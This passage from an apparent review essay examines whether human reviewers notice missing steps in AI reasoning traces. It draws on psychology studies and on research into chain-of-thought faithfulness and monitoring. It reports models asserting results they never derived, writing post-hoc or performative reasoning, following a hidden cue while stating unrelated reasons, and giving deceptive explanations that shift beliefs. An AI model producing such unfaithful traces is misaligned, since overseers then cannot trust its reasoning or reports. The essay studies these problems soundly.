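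In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they regarded as atypical, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. Experts can therefore share a standard for most of what they read and still differ over how much an author may leave out.

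Whether a text contains a step is usually a matter of fact. Nobody in these studies thought that The Gap mentioned prime numbers, but whether it needed to depends on what its readers may take for granted. An experimenter who labels The Gap "flawed" and counts every approval as a missed flaw would record two of Weber's mathematicians as missing something that both had described aloud. The label is objective only if the experimenter specifies which facts a solution may use without proof and tells the reviewers.

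### What complete formalization found

Mathematicians can make the standard for a complete proof fully explicit by rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. Proofs written for human readers can be very long. One example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, or nearer 10,000 by other counts, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American (2015). Few people could check that much work, and in *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat trust and consensus as part of the proof's history.

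In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days. The work revealed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. None invalidated the theorem, since the computer-checked proof reaches the same result.

The experts were therefore right to believe the classification, although they had accepted arguments that contained mistakes. This is what one would expect of readers who judge whether a step can be made to work and don't verify it exactly as printed. It doesn't show how often experts miss gaps, because errors are different from omissions, and nobody knows how many people had read each page closely or how many errors they had noticed and silently corrected.

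Wherever the printed proof skipped steps, the formal version had to include them, and the computer confirmed that they were sound. But it could not confirm that the original author had those steps in mind, a limit of formalization that matters for traces.

### From proofs to traces

Mathematicians give colleagues the benefit of the doubt because a colleague has a record of competence and could probably supply a missing step if asked. A trace gives a reviewer less basis for that trust. The best models now prove important theorems, but a model can also assert a result it never derived, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the Putnam problem. A model could write the three lines of The Gap whether or not it had derived the result. If a reviewer asks for the missing step, a capable model can produce one even if that step played no part in its original answer.

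A reviewer may not know the standard either. Weber's participants could at least guess what the course had covered. Someone reading a trace has only the prompt, which rarely specifies what the model may assume. For mathematical traces, reviewers could agree on a list of permitted theorems or ask for a formal proof, which would settle whether the answer is justified. No such list exists for an agent's explanation of why it deleted a file, so two careful reviewers could notice the same missing reason and still disagree about whether the agent needed to give it.

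## Why an incomplete explanation can feel complete

A reviewer can miss a gap in a chain of thought and finish reading with the feeling that it explained the answer, without ever asking whether it did. Psychologists have studied this feeling for decades, mostly with everyday objects and short texts. More recently, researchers have studied people who used chains of thought to answer logic questions.

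Feeling informed is different from trusting the model and from believing that no step is missing. A reader of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution may feel that she now sees why there are no solutions for n ≥ 2, whether or not she trusts the model or thinks the full proof is written out. One of Weber's mathematicians understood The Gap and would have accepted it from a colleague, yet saw exactly what the student had left out. Another reader might thoroughly distrust a model and still overlook a missing step.

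### Knowing how a zipper works

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the researchers first taught participants a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work. They next answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

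People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they can explain it. Researchers have since found it in children and in both experts and novices.

People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. One likely reason for the difference is that people can test whether they remember a capital by trying to name it, but they seldom have to explain a whole mechanism. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests another reason, that people who understand what they can observe about something assume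 they also understand what underlies it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly proposes that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it.

A reader could make the same mistake about an argument. In the Putnam solution, she can easily see that the sentence about "careful examination" is meant to rule out every n above 1. If she had to explain how the examination ruled them out, she might find that she couldn't.

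The main objection to using this research to explain how people read traces is that Rozenblit and Keil measured what people know about their own understanding, not what they perceive in a text. Someone who overrates her knowledge of zippers before seeing an explanation of them can't have misread one. Applying the research to traces requires assuming that a reader who feels she understands why an answer follows will take that feeling as a sign that the trace explained it.

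Two works give this assumption some support. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) argues that people often infer that they understand something rather than directly sensing what they know, so they can reach that conclusion from the wrong evidence. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. But neither work tests whether readers then misjudge what the text contains. A confident reader might instead think that she understands the result even though the trace never explained it.

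The cause of the drop is also in doubt. For two decades, researchers assumed that explaining an item lowers people's ratings by revealing gaps in their knowledge of it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered studies and found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Thinking about zippers can't reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of snow, so at least part of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence. Asking reviewers to explain a trace could therefore make them less confident without showing them which step is missing.

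### Contradictions that readers missed

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) had 94 psychology students each read three short texts, on the Black Death in England, currency devaluation, and politics in the media. In two of the three, the last two sentences contradicted each other. The researchers told the students to search for contradictions and showed them two in a practice text. The students could take as long as they liked and reread anything. They then rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction in a text but rated their understanding of that text 3 or 4.

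In the second-to-last sentence of the text on the Black Death, the disease leaves landlords with far fewer serfs to work for them. In the sound version, the serfs then win their freedom because their labor is in greater demand. In one faulty version, they win it because demand has fallen and their numbers have risen. In the other, the disease also kills much of the nobility, which breaks the bond between serfs and lords, creates a class of mobile workers and so increases the number of workers available.

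Both faulty versions contradict the sentence just before them, but the first presents the contradiction as given information and the second presents it as new. When students read only the faulty paragraph, illusions occurred in 6% of cases with the given version and 15% with the new one. When two sound paragraphs came first, the rates rose to 23% and 51%. Students in the longer condition raised about as many false alarms about the same two sentences in sound texts (19% against 15%), so they were not simply more reluctant to report problems.

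A supervisor who saw only the students' ratings would have had trouble telling who had found the contradiction. Across the four conditions, students who found it gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 97 of 122 cases (80%), and those who missed it did so in 45 of 66 (68%). Students who found the contradiction could fairly claim to understand the text, including what was wrong with it.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar term or a statement that doesn't fit, rather than actively checking their comprehension. This takes almost no effort and usually works. If they are right, a missing step should be even harder to notice than a contradiction, because it doesn't leave two conflicting statements on the page. The exception is a reader who gets stuck, like Selden and Selden's student on the last step of The Gap.

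The researchers attribute the higher rates for new information to Haviland and Clark's matching process, in which readers compare only the given part with earlier material. In Hornby's experiment with briefly shown pictures, people instead missed more errors in the given part. The difference may come from the tasks, since Hornby's participants could not look at the picture again. If a reviewer has the Putnam solution in front of her, the mention of a "careful examination" might prompt her to look back for it and discover that it isn't there.

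Unlike the given versions, each new version also contained an argument that made sense in isolation, such as the one about the death of the nobles. The experiment could not separate the effect of these arguments from the effect of the wording. Some students may have accepted the conclusion because it came with a reason, without comparing it with the previous sentence.

In an earlier study, which the researchers describe but did not publish separately, people read a 1,600-word text in which a late passage contradicted something they could infer from the rest. Of these readers, 95% were confident they had understood the passage. In interviews afterwards, none said they had noticed the conflict and let it pass. They had not been told to look for contradictions, so they were more like people who read a long trace for its general sense than like graders.

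### Reasons with nothing in them

If a reason can satisfy people just by being there, an empty one might work as well as a good one. The best-known evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a library copying machine in New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Anyone who wants to use a copier has to make copies, so this reason adds no information.

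When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually grant small favors to anyone who offers a reason, but pay attention to the reason when the favor inconveniences them.

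These percentages come from very small groups. For small favors, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 with the empty one, so the famous effect is a difference of five people. Gelman's *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. With small and large favors combined, 37.5% agreed without a reason and 50% with the empty one, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The claim that the empty reason works only for small favors is also uncertain, because the difference between the two effects is 33 points with a standard error of 19. In addition, one of the two experimenters knew what the researchers expected to find.

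Later attempts did not reproduce the result. In Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), people at copying machines were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said they felt really sick, so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to replicate the result. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is much weaker than the claim popular books have taken from the experiment, that any reason works as well as a good one.

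Even if the effect is real, letting someone use a copier is not a judgment about their reason. A person might step aside to be polite while thinking the reason was silly.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, came closer to measuring such judgments. They built a mock-up of an app that recommends meals and asked 30 people to use it to plan a diet for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

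Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. Nine people with empty explanations, ten with real ones and two with none agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The questionnaire also asked whether the scope and content of the explanations were "just right", which is about the closest question in this research to whether an explanation was complete. Eight people in each of the two groups given explanations agreed.

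The groups were tiny, and everyone in them had a background in IT. The empty explanations also weren't entirely empty, because they included a promise. The app in the scenario recommended a salad for lunch to a mother who disliked salad, and the group with empty explanations read that she would get the best result from this choice "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Four people in that group chose the salad, as did four people with real explanations, but nobody without an explanation did. Three others with empty explanations noticed that something was missing, at least when they had to act on it. They said that they did not have enough information to override her preference.

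Poor explanations can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Most people have opinions about pop songs, so they could compare the AI's prediction with their own judgment. A reviewer reading a trace on an unfamiliar subject may have no opinion to compare it with.

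### What chains of thought did to users' judgments

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) studied people reading real chains of thought. In the study, 559 Americans solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, with an AI chatbot beside the questions. They had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem but could submit any answer. One group of 187 saw only the model's answer. A second group of 183 saw the full chain of thought first and had to press a button to see the answer. The remaining 189 saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer.

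The researchers had chosen problems on which the models got only half the answers right, so participants had good reason to check. At the end, each participant estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved correctly.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
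| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either other group, and they overestimated their scores significantly more than people who saw only answers. Summaries made no significant difference to scores or overestimation, but both kinds of trace raised trust.

Everyone guessed they had scored about eight, and the estimates of people who saw full traces were almost identical to those of people who saw no reasoning. The gap between estimated and actual scores widened because people with full traces did worse and did not notice. Within each group, estimates were almost unrelated to scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10.

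After each problem, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In every group, they were about five to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Reading the model's reasoning traces neither increased nor significantly reduced this difference, so it did not help participants tell which of their own answers to doubt.

Fernandes and colleagues then asked why overestimation varied between the groups. They used a mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment changes an intermediate factor that in turn predicts the outcome. They tested two factors, trust and "hedonic appeal", meaning how interesting, exciting and novel people found the chatbot. Both kinds of trace raised hedonic appeal by 0.45 standard deviations and trust by somewhat less. With both factors in the model, each standard deviation of appeal predicted 0.15 standard deviations more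 overestimation, while trust was no longer a significant predictor. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.15 gives an indirect effect through appeal of about 0.07 standard deviations.

The researchers interpret this as a sign of processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. In their account, a smooth, well-organized trace is pleasant to read, and readers mistake that pleasure for evidence that they are doing well.

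The analysis only modestly supports this account. Full traces raised overestimation by about 0.34 standard deviations, of which the path through hedonic appeal explains roughly a fifth. For summaries, the total effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Trust and hedonic appeal were also strongly correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate. And because participants rated the chatbot after finishing all the problems, those who believed they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

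Readers can evidently find traces exciting and novel on average without finding them easy to read. All three groups reported about the same workload, and about a tenth of the participants with full traces complained that the text was too long or confusing. One said the responses were "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down".

The design makes it hard to tell why full traces lowered scores. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full traces, so the researchers used GPT-5 for the answers and summaries but a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. The two models did equally well on the chosen problems, but they may have written differently or made mistakes that were harder to spot. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer, while the summary group saw everything at once. Fernandes and her co-authors argue that the button gave people a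 chance to think for themselves, so any effect it had should have been to raise scores. That is plausible, but the delay could also have led some people to work from a confusing trace and never look at the answer.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone does not have these problems, because GPT-5 produced both and nobody had to press a button. Adding a summary raised trust and enjoyment but did not change scores. This result is also more relevant to everyday use, since most users of commercial models see summaries.

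The study offers less evidence about gaps. The researchers did not delete any steps or ask participants whether the reasoning was complete. They did ask whether the reasoning matched the model's final answer, and people rated the match at 81 out of 100 for full traces and 77 for summaries. Their confidence in the model's answers averaged 78 and 77, respectively, although the models had been right only half the time when the researchers tested them. A trace can match its answer and be wrong throughout, so a high match rating was not necessarily a mistake. The confidence ratings were much too high, but false premises could have misled people as easily as missing ones.

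Many participants probably did not read closely enough to fill anything in. Of those who saw full traces, 35% said they mainly took answers from the chatbot. Another 31% said they used the reasoning as a guide, including one who felt that it had "increased my confidence in selecting the right answer". Only 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning, as did 29% of those who saw summaries. These participants had their own reasoning for comparison, so they were the most likely to notice a missing step, but also the best placed to supply it themselves and credit the model with it.

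Participants' own accounts of how carefully they had checked seem to have been unreliable. Those who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.18. Similarly, mathematicians' memories of skimming proofs did not match their eye movements.

### Explanations that support a false claim

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT that tested whether an explanation changes what people believe. The 589 participants rated their belief in each of a set of true and false news headlines on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also read a reason, which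 GPT-3, a model from 2020, had written by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because". Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved belief further in the wrong direction, by another 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones.

The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this comparison. The difference may arise because an honest explanation often confirms what a person already thinks, which leaves little room for change, while a deceptive one usually contradicts it.

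People who trusted AI systems more were more easily swayed by wrong labels, but trust did not significantly increase the extra influence of explanations. An explanation can apparently persuade people who don't especially trust its source, perhaps because they take its claims as new evidence. For false headlines, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were more likely to believe a deceptive explanation.

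Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations into valid ones, whose truth would guarantee the AI's verdict, and invalid ones, whose truth would not. For false headlines, people's belief was 0.35 points lower after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one. So readers responded to whether a reason supported its conclusion, even though nobody had told them to check. For true headlines, the estimated difference was 0.31 points but not statistically significant. The researchers infer that validity matters only when the headline is false, but the two estimates are too close to support that contrast.

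An invalid explanation is similar to a trace with a gap because its reasons don't connect to its conclusion, but how similar depends on the size of the break. In its summary of the experiment, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline. A reader can reject such an explanation because it is off topic. In the solution to Henry's bike trip, every line is on topic, and only the subtraction is missing.

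## Whether readers see the connections the model used

A trace can contain every step its conclusion needs and still leave readers to work out how the steps are connected. When readers fill in these connections, they assume that the model used them. Suppose the solution about Henry's bike trip had kept its missing line, so that it ran 60 − 20 = 40, then 40 − 15 = 25. A reader will assume that the model wrote 25 because it had just written 40. The arithmetic supports that reading, but the model might have written 25 whatever the line before it said.

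Like a missing premise, a wrong link matters mainly to a reviewer who wants to know how the model reached its answer. She can end up with a false account of the reasoning even if every line in it is true.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify the links a model used. They first needed a record of which sentences in a trace influenced which others, and they built it by experiment:

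1. They had a model solve a problem and split its trace into sentences.
2. They picked one sentence as the target and deleted a single earlier sentence, leaving the rest in place.
3. They gave the model the problem and the shortened trace, and had it write the target sentence again.
4. A second model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. A rating of 2 or lower out of 10 meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or higher meant that it did not. The researchers set aside the ratings in between.

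In symbols, let q be the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences of the trace, and M the next sentence that the model writes when given some text. Then sentence i influences target t, written sᵢ → sₜ, under this condition:

sᵢ → sₜ if and only if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ), for i < t − 1

The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most probable next word, so the same input always gave the same sentence, and only the deletion could change it. The condition i < t − 1 excludes the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses its latest sentence will write it again.

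The researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice questions based on 30 traces, in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved 15 grade-school mathematics problems. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants had to choose the sentence whose removal would change the target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

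Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Training in science or technology, frequent use of AI, familiarity with reasoning traces and spending longer on a question made no significant difference. How well participants expected to do was also unrelated to their scores.

The average combines two very different results. People got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, while guessing would get about 25%. They evidently saw some of the links in DeepSeek-R1's traces. On Qwen3's they did reliably worse than guessing, since the standard error across participants is under one percentage point, so they must have shared a preference for wrong options.

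Their agreement with one another supports this. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants picked the same sentence. The body of the paper reports that 40% of these shared answers, or 10 of 25, were correct. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions. The most popular answer was also correct on 40% of all 50 questions. Shared answers were therefore somewhat more accurate than individual ones, but most were still wrong.

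### What the test counts as an influence

One of the paper's examples is a problem about James, who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence says that each sprint is 60 meters. The obvious source is an earlier sentence that restates the whole problem, including that distance. The other three options contain no numbers, and one is just "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Elsewhere, the test sometimes marked filler phrases like that one as the influential sentence, including in two of the four questions below, where most participants agreed on a wrong answer.

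| Target sentence | What most participants chose | What the deletion test marked |
|---|---|---|
| A 100% increase is doubling | An earlier remark that a 100% increase would double the value | A statement that repairs raised a house's value by 150% |
| Does Carla lose her download progress? | A statement that she must restart from the beginning | "First, let me break down the problem into parts" |
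| "Wait, is that right?" | A calculation of the discounted price of a glass | "Okay, let's see" |
| Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | A statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep" |

In the question about glasses, deleting "Okay, let's see" from the start of the trace made the model write a conclusion near the end, where it had originally expressed doubt. No reader could have predicted this effect from the meaning of the words, but it concerns the model's manner of writing more than its reasoning about prices. Someone who said that the model doubted its total because of the discount calculation would be wrong by this test, but might still fully understand the solution.

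The question about Carla's download has a different problem. After the researchers deleted a sentence announcing that the model would break the problem down, the model wrote a replacement for the target sentence that begins "Let me break it down step by step." Similarly, in a question about vacuum cleaners, the model started restating the problem again after the researchers deleted its first restatement. Levy and colleagues excluded the sentence immediately before the target to avoid this, but a model can evidently restore a sentence from further back too. The target then changes because the restored sentence has taken its place, which is poor evidence that the target drew on the deleted sentence.

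Deletion can also miss an influence. The trace about sheep states twice that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, the second time just before the target. Removing the first statement changes nothing, so participants who chose it were marked wrong, even though the calculation 4 × 20 needs that fact.

Much longer stretches of a trace can be redundant. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took traces on harder mathematics problems and cut off everything after the point where the model could answer. They then removed sentences one after another, keeping a deletion only if the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened trace still resembled something it would write. Their best method left only 18% to 31% of the sentences that remained after the initial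 cut, depending on the model and the problems. With this much redundancy, deleting one sentence often leaves others that can serve the same purpose.

The result for the house question is harder to explain away. Participants thought the model was repeating its earlier remark about doubling, but it made the same point when that remark was deleted. Perhaps the model used the remark when it was there and relied on general knowledge when it was not. Deleting the remark can't show whether that happened or the remark had no effect in the first place.

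The choice of material probably made filler phrases more prominent. To keep the reading manageable, Levy and colleagues took targets only from the first 20 sentences of each trace, which often restate the problem and lay out plans. They also chose easy problems, all of which both models solved, so that participants could concentrate on the links. They expect the result to hold elsewhere but have not tested that.

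The task was also unusual, because participants had to predict how a model would behave if a sentence were removed from its reasoning. They were not asked which lines had seemed connected as they read. The results are good evidence that people cannot make this prediction, and the shared wrong answers suggest that they try to make it from the ordinary meaning of the text. The results are weaker evidence that people misread which earlier result a calculation uses. On a question about a dance class, most participants correctly linked "Let me calculate 25% of 16" to the line that had worked out that 16 students remained.

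### Text as working memory

In a later paper, *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain why a trace could help a model and still mislead its readers. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever you needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations or a private code, and you might do several calculations in your head for each result you wrote down. An observer who read the board as an explanation could easily misunderstand how you solved the problem.

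Their other example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones and add it to the list. To get 42, it multiplies the first number by the fifth, the second by the fourth and so on, then adds the products: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. The list does not show how the earlier numbers produce 42, so someone who saw only the list might notice that 42 is three times 14 and wrongly conclude that the program had tripled the last number.

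Levy and colleagues take this as a warning that the written steps may leave out most of the computation and that the model may not use words as a reader understands them. A program could, for instance, add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 before using it. This example shows that a private code could work, but not that current models write "maybe I should reconsider" to mean something else. The effect of filler phrases on later sentences is consistent with a private code, but also with the simpler explanation that small changes in wording can change what a model writes next.

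### Finding the step where a solution goes wrong

Another study of human readers had a much more favorable result. In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to train models by concentrating on the "critical step" in a trace, which is the step that most raises the model's success rate. They measure that rate by stopping the trace after each step, having the model finish it several times from there, and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

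To test whether people would agree with the method, they showed 50 college students five traces and offered four steps from each, one chosen by the method and three at random. The shares of students who picked the method's step were 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56%. The average was 66%, more than twice what Levy and colleagues found.

The students had an easier question, however. All five traces ended in wrong answers, the students saw the right answer, and the instructions asked which step was most critical to the model's failure. In the trace where 88% agreed, the model counts a microwave, a lamp, four cars, a stove, a toaster and a bed. It notes that the cars add four to the total, but then puts the total at five after adding the stove. A student who knows that the total should be nine can find the line where the count goes wrong without any insight into which sentences the model relied on.

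Agreement was lower when the failure could be placed at more than one step. In one problem, the model is told that September 1 was a week ago and has to give the date 24 hours from now. At step 2 it works out that today is September 8, then writes that it may be overcomplicating things. At step 3 it concludes that today's date is irrelevant. The method picked step 2, as did 44% of the students, but 32% picked step 3. Both answers are defensible, since the model could still have recovered at step 2 but was committed to the mistake by step 3.

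The method's choices are also an imperfect standard. The critical step should by definition improve the model's chances, but in the counting problem the method chose the step with the miscount. It used only four simulated continuations per step in the main experiments, so chance may have affected some of its choices. The study is best read as evidence that people can locate a visible mistake when they know there is one.

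### Which steps change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps more carefully. At each point in a trace they had the model write 50 new continuations and counted how many reached the same final answer as the original. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that share:

advantage = (share reaching the original answer with the step included) − (share reaching it from just before the step)

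Unlike deletion, this method never gives the model a trace with a step missing. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the share by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model checks its work twice, first for an error in the problem setup and then for an error in the coordinates of point A. The first check had no effect on which answer the model reached. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the original answer from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues describe the two checks as indistinguishable from the text alone. That is a little strong, because the second check names a specific possible error, and a reader could reasonably expect more from it. But a reader who assumed both checks were useful would be wrong about the first.

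Consequential steps made up only about 2% of all steps in the main test traces, which came from a small Qwen3 model. The researchers then tested whether other models could find these steps by reading the traces. Without special training, even the best of these judges fell far short of the best score possible given the measurements. Training helped, but the results were much better for traces with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in those traces, against 8% to 16% in traces with right answers.

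This difference may help explain why the two groups of human readers performed so differently. Yu and colleagues used only traces with wrong answers, while Levy and colleagues used problems that the models solved correctly. Mistakes are easy to notice, but the sentence that led the model to a correct solution may look like all the others. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Du and colleagues also warn that some of the difference in their own results may be spurious, because wrong answers often came from the final line, which states the answer and is easy to pick out.

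A step can have no measured importance and still be essential to the argument. If Henry's problem is easy for a model, it will reach 25 from any point in the trace, so the line "60 − 20 = 40" doesn't affect the answer and scores zero. Du and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. Their measure shows where the final answer could still change, while a reviewer who calls the line essential is describing the logic of the solution. She is wrong only if she concludes that the model's answer depended on it.

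The researchers also used the measure on moral judgments, where readers can't check the reasoning with arithmetic. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. One version of the prompt included a cue suggesting the opposite. The model followed the cue 95% of the time, and the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most of the traces written with the cue, then, none of the stated reasons made a measurable difference to the verdict. A reader who saw those reasons followed by a verdict would naturally assume they had led to it.

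### Steps written after the answer has settled

Models sometimes keep writing out reasoning towards an answer they already favor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. They treated a probability above 0.3 as commitment and compared when it occurred with when the answer appeared in the text.

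In one problem, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had to identify which of five students ran with the greatest average speed. It gave the correct name, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97 from the first step. It then spent ten more steps correctly calculating the speeds and concluded that Evelyn was the fastest. Anyone reading the trace would link the conclusion to the calculations, which do justify it, but by this measure the model did not get its answer from them.

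Across all models and problems, the internal measure and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, and 58.0% were "confabulated steps", in which the text continued while the internal probability barely moved. Two further tests suggest that the models did not need many of these steps to reach the answer. Replacing their text hardly changed accuracy, and cutting a trace off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

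The 58% figure calls for caution, though, because a step counts as confabulated when the text and the internal measure disagree and the probability is flat, even at a low value. According to an appendix, about 85% of these events came from traces in which the model did not commit to the answer two or more steps before stating it. Long stretches of reasoning after an early commitment, as in the running problem, must therefore account for a much smaller share. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, and it can reflect the wording of an answer instead of the model's grasp of it. In one trace, the model proved that a quantity is at least 16, but the probability of "16" jumped from 0 to 1 only at the next step, when the model stated the result.

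Li and colleagues argue that readers would miss most of this, but their evidence comes mainly from models. Three AI judges labeled 82% of the cases they saw as early commitment to an answer, and their majority label matched the automatic one only 24% of the time. Part of that mismatch arose because the judges gave one label per trace while the automatic method labeled each step. According to the main text, the judges saw only the trace, but according to an appendix, they also received summary signals from the measurements. Three people also labeled 100 cases, and they too saw a summary of the model's internal trajectory. These labels therefore don't show what a person would notice from the text alone. The judges described by Du and colleagues and by Nikankin and colleagues were also models.

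### When a task requires written reasoning

Defenders of trace monitoring can reply that most of these problems were too easy. Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace should be more dependable on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 works, one by Scott Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, as observing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

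Their own measurements give this reply some support. Traces on problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, almost always contained at least one consequential step. Traces on grade-school problems, the kind Levy and colleagues used, were less likely to contain one. A reader who thinks the reasoning made a difference is therefore more likely to be right when the problem is hard.

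Fewer tasks now count as hard, however. When Du and colleagues turned on a small model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. The share rose less in larger models. UK AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra can solve competition problems with no written working. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the model needed written working to solve a problem she finds difficult.

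Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence for or against the reply. The text and the internal measure agreed least on the tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy most (correlation −0.42), which seems to count against the reply. But this pattern depends on one set of planning problems, which models almost always failed without written reasoning and nearly always solved with it. When that set is excluded, the correlation is 0.09 and not statistically significant.

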